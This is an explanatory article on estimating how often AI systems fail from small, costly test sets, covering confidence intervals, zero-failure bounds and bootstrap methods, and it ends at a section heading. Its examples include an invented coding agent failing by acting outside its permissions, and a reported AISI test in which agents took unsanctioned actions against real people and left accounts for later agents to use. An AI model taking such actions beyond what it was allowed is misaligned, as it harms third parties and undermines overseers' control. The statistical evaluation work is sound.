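# Estimating how often an AI system fails when tests are few, expensive and out of date

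## What a failure probability and its confidence band mean

The failure probability of an AI system is the chance that one trial, on a task drawn from a stated mix, ends in a failure of a stated kind. Developers, customers and regulators need this figure to decide whether to release a system and how closely to monitor it, and they have to estimate it from tests. This is easy when tests are inexpensive and the system doesn't change, because they can run many thousands of trials and count the failures. But many AI systems are expensive to test and change often. One trial of an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) may take hours of computing and an expert's time to judge, and the developer may replace the system before testing ends. The assessor then has a few dozen or a few hundred results, most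 of them passes, and must estimate how high the failure probability could still be.

Engineers met this problem long before AI. In software reliability engineering, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, explain, reliability is the chance that a program runs without failure for a given time in a given environment. The field's term for the mix of inputs that a program meets in use is the operational profile, or operating distribution. Let P(x) be the probability that task x comes up in that use, and q(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The failure probability is the sum over all tasks:

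p = Σ P(x) · q(x)

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes the same quantity as a long-run frequency, the share of wrong responses in an endless sequence of random inputs. For a conventional program, q(x) is 0 or 1 because the program always does the same thing given the same input and state. An AI agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so q(x) can take any value from 0 to 1.

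### An invented example

In this invented example, a company wants to let a coding agent, an AI agent that edits and runs software, work on its code. The agent may change files in the project it is working on, but it may not, for example, read stored passwords or alter another team's code. A failure is any run in which the agent acts outside its permissions, and the company tolerates a failure probability of 1% per run.

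Its testers write 40 test tasks, called scenarios, in 8 families of 5. The scenarios in a family are variations on one kind of job. The testers run each scenario 5 times, for a total of 200 runs, and find 4 failures. Three come from a single scenario and the fourth from a scenario in a different family, so the other six families have no failures.

Four failures in 200 runs is 2%. But 2% of what, exactly?

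### The four parts of the definition

A failure probability is well defined only when the assessor specifies the system version, the operating distribution, the unit of trial and what counts as a failure. Changing any one of these can change the probability a lot.

The version covers more than the underlying model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, also counts the system prompt, document retrieval, filters and request routing as part of it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, or 8%. None of the seven models failed at that average rate. The counts imply 9 failing runs out of 43 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), 1 out of 35 for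 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none in the 44 runs of the other five models. The figures also don't carry over to ordinary use, because AISI had opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show how much the operating distribution matters with a two-task example in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on the task that makes up the rest. Its failure probability is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. If the two shares were swapped, the same agent would fail 35% of the time. In the invented company, the family with three failures has a failure rate of 3 in 25, or 12%, and the family with one failure has a rate of 4%. The testers gave all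 eight families equal weight, which produced an estimate of 2%. With the same test results, the estimate would rise to 6.3% if the 12% family made up half of the company's real work and the other seven shared the rest equally. If the 12% family made up only a hundredth of the work, the estimate would fall to 0.7%, which is below the tolerated rate.

The distribution includes even the wording of requests. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That result does not show how often wording causes failures in use, because that depends on which formats users choose.

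A failure rate depends on the unit of trial, which may be a run, a request, a scenario or a day, so two rates are comparable only if they share a unit. In the company's tests, 2% of runs failed, 5% of scenarios (2 of 40) failed at least once in five runs, and 25% of families (2 of 8) contained a failure. AISI's count also depends on the unit. Its 10 failing runs contained 19 separate unsanctioned actions, most of them from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

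The failure probability for the same code depends on whether the rule for failure is "fails the automated tests" or "a maintainer would send it back". METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measured this difference in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with an automated grader. (A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a run failed.) The maintainers re-approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, so METR scaled its results to that baseline. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

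### The test set and the tasks beyond it

The company may want to know how the agent does on these 40 scenarios, or on all the work that resembles them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. One minus either accuracy is a failure probability. The best estimate may be nearly the same for both, but theAI system's failure probability has a different uncertainty in each case.

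The reason lies in two sources of variation. Repeated runs of one scenario differ because the agent behaves partly at random. Scenarios also differ from one another in how often the agent fails on them. Write M for the number of scenarios, N for the runs of each, w for the average of q(1−q) over the scenarios, and τ² for the variance of q from scenario to scenario. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the average score as an estimate for the wider population:

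(τ² + w/N) / M

For the fixed test set, the τ² term drops out and the variance is w/(NM), which extra runs can bring as close to zero as the budget allows. Reducing τ²/M requires more scenarios, because extra runs don't affect it.

In the company's data, the standard error, the square root of this variance, is about 0.8 percentage points for the 40 scenarios themselves and about 1.6 points for the wider population of similar scenarios. Rerunning the same 40 scenarios indefinitely would reduce the 1.6 points only to about 1.4. These figures are rough, because all the information on how scenarios differ comes from just two of them, and the calculation ignores similarities between scenarios in the same family. Treating the 200 runs as 200 independent trials would give 1.0 point, which is too small for the wider population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this pooling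 because several answers to one question are not independent draws. He also calculates that, if the difficulty of questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering it four times cuts the variance by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

Published intervals can measure different kinds of uncertainty. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks for business software, reports a 95% interval calculated from five complete runs of the task set. Its documentation states that the interval reflects run-to-run variability on a fixed set, so it is sound for benchmark accuracy but does not indicate how a system will perform on new tasks. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, shows that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals are wider for generalized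 accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. It also shows that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also offers a generalized linear mixed model, which can narrow the wider intervals but requires further assumptions.

The company needs the wider interval to decide on permissions, because its programmers will not give the agent those same 40 scenarios. Which scenarios the agent fails still matters for repair. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can target failures on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks each time. Three failures in five runs of one scenario look like a weakness that developers could find and fix.

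### Intervals, coverage and the upper bound

Small counts can vary widely by chance. If the agent's true failure probability were 1% and the 200 runs were independent, the testers would still see four or more failures about one time in seven. The observed 2% therefore does not show that the agent exceeds the tolerated rate. A confidence interval gives the range of failure probabilities that are reasonably compatible with the observed count.

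A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, would produce ranges containing the true failure probability about 95% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure rather than any single range, which either contains the true value or does not. A confidence band is a set of such ranges over time or across conditions, for instance one for each month of testing.

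For a safety decision, usually only the top of the range matters, so the assessor compares the upper bound of a one-sided interval with the tolerated rate. Zhao gives an example claim for a customer-service system: accept a given version for handling one billing dispute only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. The threshold is hypothetical, but the claim is a good template because it fixes the version, the customers, the unit and the severity of failure before anyone sees a result.

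A credible interval contains p with a stated probability, say 95%, given the test results and a prior, which is a judgement about p before the tests. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, interpret the same count of failures both with and without a prior. If the prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and N independent trials produce k failures, the updated distribution of p is a beta distribution with parameters k+1 and N−k+1. For 4 failures in 200 trials, it peaks at 2%, the observed proportion, and has a mean of about 2.5%. Only a credible interval gives the probability that p lies inside it, and only for someone who accepts the prior and the model, though people often read confidence intervals this way too.

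Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value, and it can be lower than the stated confidence level. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked this by simulation, where the true value is known. The study drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 simulated test results for each rate at each of four sample sizes, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual textbook interval, which relies on the bell curve, had a coverage of 92.5% instead of 95%. This figure is an average over success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it does not measure coverage for rare failures in particular.

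### Errors that more tests do not remove

The intervals so far cover only sampling error, which comes from chance in which tasks were drawn and how the runs went. This error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of independent trials. Model error is a mistake in the assumptions that connect the tests to the claim, and it can remain no matter how many tests are run. Zhao names three sources of model error: an unrepresentative operating distribution, a biased judge and an unjustified assumption of independence.

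Suppose the family with a 12% failure rate makes up half of the company's work. Ten thousand more runs, with the families weighted equally, would produce a narrow interval near 2% that excludes the agent's actual failure rate of about 6%.

Wrongly assuming that test runs are independent makes the evidence look larger than it is. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so the outcome of one run could depend on an earlier run. Zhao notes that 2,000 linked responses may contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. A correct interval can also become outdated if the system or its use changes.

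### The cost of rarity

Even with a perfect model, rare failures are expensive to measure. The standard error of a proportion from N independent trials is √(p(1−p)/N). Divide it by p to express it relative to the quantity itself, and for small p the result is close to 1/√(Np). Setting this equal to a wanted relative error r gives the number of trials that direct sampling requires, as in Beck and Zuev's derivation:

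N ≈ 1 / (p r²)

A relative error of 10% takes 10,000 trials when p = 1% and 10 million when p = 0.00001. The formula also implies that the expected number of failures, Np, must equal 1/r², so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. The company has four failures, which corresponds to a relative error of 50% even if it treats its runs as independent.

Here r is one standard error, and making it a firm limit on the error takes more trials. *Safe Start* (2026) uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, to show that 20 times as many trials keep the estimate within a relative distance r of the truth with 95% confidence. The inequality is cautious, so the number needed is usually smaller. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for an absolute margin d instead, n ≥ (z/d)² p, where z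 is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the company expected a true rate of 0.5% and wanted a margin of half a percentage point, to stay under its 1% limit, it would need about 770 randomly chosen tests. One advantage of direct sampling, Beck and Zuev observe, is that its accuracy does not depend on how many variables describe the task or how irregular the set of failing cases is.

Small probabilities are worth this trouble because systems run many times. If uses are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

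1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.00001, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 uses is about 63%. At the company's tolerated failure rate of 1% per run, a team that starts the agent 50 times a day would have a 39% chance of at least one failure on any given day. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure is a more practical measure of reliability than the failure probability for a single task. They restrict their model to tasks that each begin in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. This restriction matters because the result changes if failures cluster. If failures with the same average rate of 0.00001 always came in bursts of a hundred, the chance of any failure in 100,000 uses would be nearer 1% than 63%.

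## Intervals from direct counts, including zero failures

The invented company's testers saw 4 failures in 200 runs of the coding agent. To compare that count with the tolerated rate of 1%, they have to turn it into an interval. Statisticians commonly use four formulas for this, and the results differ most when failures are few, as they usually are in safety testing. All four assume that the runs are independent and share one failure probability. The intervals below would be wider if they allowed for runs that fail together.

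### Four formulas for one count

Let n be the number of runs, k the number of failures and p̂ = k/n the observed failure rate. Let α be the share of repetitions in which the interval may miss the true failure rate, so α is 5% for a 95% interval. Let z be the bell-curve value, which is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

The normal-approximation interval is the textbook one:

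p̂ ± z √(p̂(1−p̂)/n)

The Wald interval treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve around the true rate, and it estimates the width of that curve from the observed rate itself. Neither step works when the rate is near zero. If no run fails, p̂ is 0, so the estimated width is also 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. If only a few runs fail, the lower end can be negative. With 200 runs, this happens at one to three failures, so the company's result of four narrowly avoids it.

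The Wilson interval also relies on the bell curve but takes its width from the candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It contains every p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors, when the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). Solving that condition for p gives

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than p̂ is, and the width does not fall to zero when k = 0.

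The Clopper–Pearson interval uses no bell curve. It works from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each count in n independent runs. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α/2:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. The lower end is the value of p at which k or more failures would occur with probability α/2. For a one-sided upper bound, α replaces α/2. Software computes the lower end as the α/2 quantile of the beta distribution Beta(k, n−k+1) and the upper end as the 1−α/2 quantile of Beta(k+1, n−k).

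The Beta–Bernoulli interval is a credible interval, here with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. It runs from the α/2 to the 1−α/2 quantile of Beta(k+1, n−k+1). The upper end is almost the same as Clopper–Pearson's, because the two beta distributions differ only by one in their second parameter.

For the company's test, the formulas give these results:

| Interval | Two-sided 95%, 4 failures in 200 | One-sided 95% upper bound, 4 failures in 200 | One-sided 95% upper bound, 0 failures in 200 |
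|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.1% to 3.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Wilson | 0.8% to 5.0% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 5.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Beta–Bernoulli, uniform prior | 0.8% to 5.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Every two-sided interval contains the tolerated rate of 1%, so the test does not show whether the agent's failure rate is above or below it. The company could not have shown with 200 runs that the agent meets the limit, because the three usable upper bounds would have been above 1% even if every run had passed.

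The Beta–Bernoulli method also gives the probability that the failure rate is below 1%, which here is about 5%. This figure depends heavily on the prior. Before any testing, a uniform prior puts only a 1% probability on a failure rate below 1%, which amounts to assuming that the agent is almost certainly too unreliable. An assessor with good evidence about similar agents would use a different prior and could get a quite different probability from the same four failures.

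### Coverage when failures are rare

In the simulation described earlier, Bowyer and colleagues used tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The normal-approximation intervals fell short of their stated coverage at these sizes, as did intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data many times. Wilson and Beta–Bernoulli intervals stayed close to their stated coverage even in the small tests, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

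The Bayesian intervals used a uniform prior, and the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution. This match guarantees that a 95% credible interval has exactly 95% coverage on average over those rates. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the credible intervals were too wide in small tests but improved quickly as data accumulated. They also ran a check with the success rate fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, which did not include failures rarer than one in twenty.

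Uniform true rates also make tests with no failures uncommon. If the rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then every count from 0 to n is equally likely, and the share of tests in which all questions pass or all fail is 2/(n+1). The normal-approximation interval has no width in those tests and misses the true rate, so its average coverage is at most 50% with 3 questions and 82% with 10. With 100 questions, only 2% of tests are like this, so they barely lower the average. But for a system with a true failure rate of 1%, 37% of tests with 100 runs would have no failures.

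The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage at any single true rate. For a true failure rate of 1%, the coverage of each two-sided 95% interval is:

| Interval | Coverage with 100 runs | Coverage with 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 63% | 87% |
| Wilson | 92% | 95% |
| Beta–Bernoulli, uniform prior | 92% | 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98% | 98% |

So the average coverage figures do not carry over to rare failures. The normal-approximation interval has 92.5% coverage in the simulation with 100 questions, but only 63% with 100 runs and a true failure rate of 1%. Its misses are dangerous because nearly all of them come from tests with no failures, where it puts the failure rate at exactly zero. The Wilson and Beta–Bernoulli intervals miss in the other direction. They exclude the true 1% when three or more of the 100 runs fail, so the assessor thinks the system is worse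 than it is.

The two-sided Beta–Bernoulli interval has another weakness at very low rates, because its lower end is never zero. After 100 clean runs, it extends from 0.025% to 3.6%. If the true rate were 0.01%, about 99% of such tests would be clean, and each clean test would produce this interval, which excludes the true rate. The upper bound is still valid, so this matters little when a decision depends only on how high the rate could be.

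*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) compares the normal-approximation, Wilson, Agresti–Coull (a relative of Wilson's) and Clopper–Pearson intervals by coverage and by margin of error relative to the failure rate. It finds that the four perform somewhat similarly for a given sample size. This is compatible with the coverage figures above, because a test must contain many failures to measure a rare rate with a modest relative margin of error, and with many failures the formulas give nearly the same interval. The finding may not hold for an assessor who has four failures or none.

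The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the safest choice for deciding whether to accept or reject a system, because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is. In the company's case it is only slightly more cautious than Wilson, with an upper bound of 4.5% instead of 4.4%. Wilson intervals suit charts and tables that compare many systems, where intervals that are consistently too wide would hide real differences. The Beta–Bernoulli interval is useful when the assessor wants a probability, for instance to calculate an expected cost, or has earlier evidence to put into the prior. The normal approximation is adequate only with dozens of failures and dozens of passes, and by then the other formulas give almost the same result.

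### When no run fails

The upper bound for a clean test has a short derivation. If the failure probability is p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1−p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the smaller this chance becomes. The one-sided upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to α:

(1−p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

Any failure probability above the 95% upper bound would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of repetitions of the n runs. For large n the bound is close to −ln(α)/n. With α = 0.05, −ln(α) is 2.996, so the 95% upper bound after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three".

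| Clean runs (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in eight, and an assessor may not be able to afford more runs with an expensive agent. The rule of three slightly overstates the upper bound, so it is safe for mental arithmetic.

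Some published bounds for tests with no failures are higher because they come from two-sided intervals. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply Clopper–Pearson to the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. When a sample has no failures, their upper bound is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. For a hundred runs without a failure, this gives 3.6%, compared with 2.95% for the one-sided bound. Both figures are valid, but a reader comparing bounds from two reports has to check that they use the same convention.

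Nazeri and colleagues also point out two inconvenient properties of the method. The lower bound stays at zero until the first failure, however many samples the assessor draws, so a clean test cannot show that a risk exists. The bounds also jump upwards whenever a failure occurs, rather than tightening steadily as samples accumulate. If the company had 299 clean runs and the 300th failed, its upper bound would rise from 1.0% to 1.6%.

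### Planning the number of runs

The same equation, solved for n, gives the size of test that could support a claim. To show that the failure probability is below p with confidence 1−α and no failures, the assessor needs

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1−p)

For p = 1% and α = 5% this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 runs. A plan that tolerates c failures needs the smallest n for which the chance of c or fewer failures, at a true rate of exactly 1%, is no more than 5%:

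Σ (from i = 0 to c) C(n, i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α

Plans that allow failures need more runs but are less likely to reject a good system, as the binomial distribution shows:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the company's limit, would still fail the 299-run test almost four times out of five. To have a good chance of passing, an agent needs either a rate far below the limit or a much longer test. A team that expects a rate near 0.1% might reasonably pay for 473 runs, since the extra 174 cut the chance of a false rejection from 26% to 8%. If the company's own agent has a true rate near the observed 2%, it has almost no chance of 299 clean runs, so its developers should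 repair it before they pay for the test.

Testers must set the number of allowed failures before they start. Suppose they plan to pass an agent after 299 runs without a failure. When they see one failure, they extend the test to 473 runs and allow one in total. If they see a second, they extend it to 628 runs and allow two. If the agent's true failure rate is 1%, each test alone would pass it at most 5% of the time, but the three together would pass it about 9% of the time because it gets three chances. Testers who want to inspect the results as they arrive need a method that allows for repeated inspection.

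The planned runs must also be independent draws from the operating distribution, so the company could not reach 299 by rerunning its 40 scenarios.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Small counts already appear in prominent safety tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) tested Anthropic's model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10. AISI counts the model's successes here, but the intervals work the same way for any yes-or-no outcome.

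AISI gives no intervals for these counts. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 7% to 65% for 3 in 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so both versions could have the same completion rate.

Two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant, so it is better to compare the rates directly. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time if the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, which is weak evidence of a difference. Bowyer and colleagues consider this test too conservative for small samples and prefer to compare the two Bayesian posteriors. With uniform priors, that comparison gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher completion rate, but the size of any improvement is very uncertain. AISI would need about 40 attempts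 with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

Other results suggest that the newer checkpoint is stronger. It completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never completed it. AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a model finishes, which gives more information about each attempt than recording only whether the model completed the attack. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

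The May page also includes results from a separate set of shorter cybersecurity tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of those estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. If we treat these six as a random sample of similar long tasks and count each once, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failing a new one is 39%. AISI says its tasks are not long enough to determine how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones.

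### The limits of failure-free testing

Because the bound after a clean test is about 3/n, each tenfold reduction in the claimed failure rate takes ten times as many clean runs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies this to the most demanding requirements. Civil aircraft, for example, had to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

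They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate and that it has already run for t₀ hours without failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the rate, the probability that it runs for a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so however long the program has run without failure, the observer can give only even odds that it will run that long again without failing. To be 50% confident of another 10⁹ hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years for a single copy.

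A similar result holds for separate runs. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next m runs all pass after n runs without a failure is (n+1)/(n+m+1). If the company's agent passed 299 runs without a failure, the formula gives a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 300. A team that starts the agent 50 times a day would reach 300 runs in six days. The uniform prior is pessimistic about a carefully built system, but the example shows that a failure rate "below 1%" can still mean a failure within days.

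Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that strong prior beliefs change the result, but argue that someone must justify those beliefs. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, after testing for a thousand hours, essentially has to believe it before the test begins. They add that methods without priors agree with theirs to within about a factor of ten, unless the prior beliefs are extremely strong.

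Kalra and Paddock applied the formula for clean tests to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

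Measuring the rate is much harder than bounding it. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock find that a few million miles without an injury could be enough to bound their rate. Direct counting is therefore usually least practical for the most severe failures, because they tend to be the rarest.

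A contributor to a system safety mailing list objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that nobody assesses a car knowing only how far it has driven. Reasoning that no one would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, the contributor and colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. They consider this more realistic, but still find that strong claims are hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

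## Bootstrap intervals for repeated and related tests

The company's testers ran each of their 40 scenarios five times, and an agent that fails a scenario once is likely to fail it again. The 200 runs therefore violate the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas' assumption of independent trials. Three of the four failures came from a single scenario. If the testers had written a different scenario in its place, those three failures probably wouldn't have occurred, and the observed failure rate would have been 0.5% instead of 2%. The interval has to account for chance in which scenarios were written, through either a formula for the standard error or the bootstrap.

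### The clustered standard error

The earlier standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, for the wider population of similar scenarios, comes from averaging the five runs of each scenario and treating the 40 averages as the data. One average is 60%, one is 20% and the other 38 are zero. Their standard deviation divided by √40 gives a standard error of 1.57 points, compared with 0.99 if all 200 runs were independent. About 80 independent runs would give the same standard error of 1.57 points, so the 200 runs have an effective sample size of about 80.

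Simple averaging works when every scenario has the same number of runs. The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for AI tests with related questions, also works when the numbers differ. Let y be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a pass, n the total number of runs and SE₀ the standard error for independent runs. In the form that Bowyer and colleagues give,

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − p̂)(yⱼ − p̂)

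where the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs i and j in the same cluster. A pair adds to the sum when both runs fail or both pass, and subtracts from it when only one fails. With scenarios as clusters, the company's standard error is 1.55 points. (The 1.57 is slightly higher because the usual standard deviation divides by 39 instead of 40.) About 97% of the correction comes from the scenario that failed three times.

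The assessor has to choose whether to cluster by scenario or by family, because scenarios in one family may also fail together. Treating the eight family averages as the data gives a standard error of 1.51 points, about the same as clustering by scenario. This is only weak evidence that scenarios within a family are unrelated, because six of the eight families had no failures.

### New scenarios or more repeats

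The correlation between runs of the same scenario determines how much a repeat is worth. It is

ρ = τ² / (τ² + w)

where τ² is again the variance between scenarios and w the average variance between runs of one scenario. The company's data give τ² ≈ 0.0073 and w ≈ 0.0125, so ρ is about 0.37. With N runs per scenario and n runs in total, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

If the company could spend its 200 runs differently, the same correlation would give these results:

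| Design | Standard error, in points | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 10 runs each | 2.1 | 45 |
| 40 scenarios, 5 runs each | 1.6 | 80 |
| 100 scenarios, 2 runs each | 1.2 | 145 |
| 200 scenarios, 1 run each | 1.0 | 200 |

For a fixed number of runs, running each scenario once gives the most precise estimate whenever ρ is above zero. If the company can do another 200 runs, rerunning the old scenarios would reduce the standard error from 1.57 to 1.47 points, while running 40 new scenarios five times each would reduce it to 1.11.

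But scenarios also cost money to write. If writing one costs as much as c runs, the number of repeats that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

N = √(c · w/τ²)

With the company's figures, five repeats per scenario is best if a scenario costs as much as about 15 runs, and a single run is best if it costs as much as one run. Some repeats are still useful for finding out whether a failure recurs, and the testers need them to estimate ρ.

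### The bootstrap step by step

A formula for the standard error does not give the shape of the uncertainty, and some estimates have no simple formula. In a bootstrap, the assessor uses the results as a stand-in for the population they came from and measures how much the estimate changes from one imitation data set to the next:

1. Choose the unit to redraw: the run, the scenario or the family. Results from different units should be independent of one another.
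2. Draw as many units as the data contain, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each unit brings all its runs with it.
3. Calculate the failure rate in the redrawn data.
4. Repeat the drawing and calculation many times, for instance 10,000, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

If one redraw of the company's 40 scenarios includes the scenario with three failures twice and omits the other failing scenario, it has 6 failures in 200 runs, or 3%. About 13% of redraws contain neither failing scenario, so the lower end of the interval is zero.

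The result depends on the unit:

| What the assessor redraws | Bootstrap standard error, in points | 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 1.0 | 0.5% to 4.0% |
| Scenarios | 1.5 | 0% to 5.5% |
| Families | 1.4 | 0% to 5.0% |
| Families, then scenarios, then runs | 2.1 | 0% to 7.5% |

Redrawing single runs is a mistake here because it treats the three related failures as independent, which is the same error as in the independent-runs formula.

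### Percentile, bias-corrected, parametric and hierarchical versions

The percentile interval takes its ends directly from the sorted bootstrap estimates. It works well when the estimate varies symmetrically and by about the same amount whatever the true rate is. Estimates of rare failure rates meet neither condition, because they have a long upper tail and vary more when the true rate is higher.

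The bias-corrected and accelerated interval (BCa) adjusts for both problems by using different percentiles. It takes one correction from the share of redraws that fall below the original estimate and another from the skewness of the data. For the company's scenarios, it raises the upper end from 5.5% to about 8.5% by placing it near the 99.9th percentile instead of the 97.5th. But only about seven of 10,000 redraws lie beyond that point, so the upper end may change noticeably when the assessor repeats the calculation.

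In a parametric bootstrap, the assessor fits a model and simulates new data from it instead of reusing the observed results. For example, the model might give the scenarios' failure rates a beta distribution, with a mean of 2% and a correlation of 0.37 between runs. The simulated data would include scenarios that fail four or five times out of five, although none did so in the real test. How often they appear depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and two failing scenarios are too few to check it.

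The hierarchical bootstrap, the last row of the table, draws families first, then scenarios within each drawn family, then runs within each drawn scenario. This follows the structure of the data, but it can overstate the uncertainty because differences between the family averages already include chance variation among scenarios and runs, and redrawing the scenarios and runs adds that variation again. As a result, the method gives the company a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 1.5 when the assessor calculates it directly from the family averages.

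### Where the bootstrap fails

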